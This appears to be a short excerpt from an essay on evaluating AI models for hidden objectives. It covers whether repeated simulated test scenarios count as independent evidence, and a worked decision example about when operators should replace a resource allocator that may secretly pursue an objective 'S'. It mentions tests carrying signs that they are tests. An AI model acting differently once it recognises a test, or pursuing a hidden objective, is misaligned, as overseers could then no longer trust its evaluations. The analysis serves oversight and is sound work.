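The 80 tests also have to be independent, and scenarios by the same designers may share signs that they are tests. Anthropic measured biased reasoning by running 12 simulated scenarios five times each for every model. That gives 60 results per model, but they are probably worth closer to 12 independent tests, and perhaps fewer because one automated tool simulated every scenario. A team with a fixed budget would usually learn more from a new scenario by a different designer than from another run of an old one.

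Operators may not need odds of 99 to 1 before they act. Suppose that replacing the allocator means a loss of 1 unit, and that keeping one with objective S means a loss of 10. Replacement is then worthwhile whenever the probability of S is above 10%, so at even odds the operators shouldn't be using the allocator. One crisis in which it treats every clinic alike lowers the probability of S to 20%, which is still too high, and a second lowers it to about 6%. If the operators relied on natural crises for this evidence, they would have to run the allocator for about four years while the probability of S was too high to justify using it.
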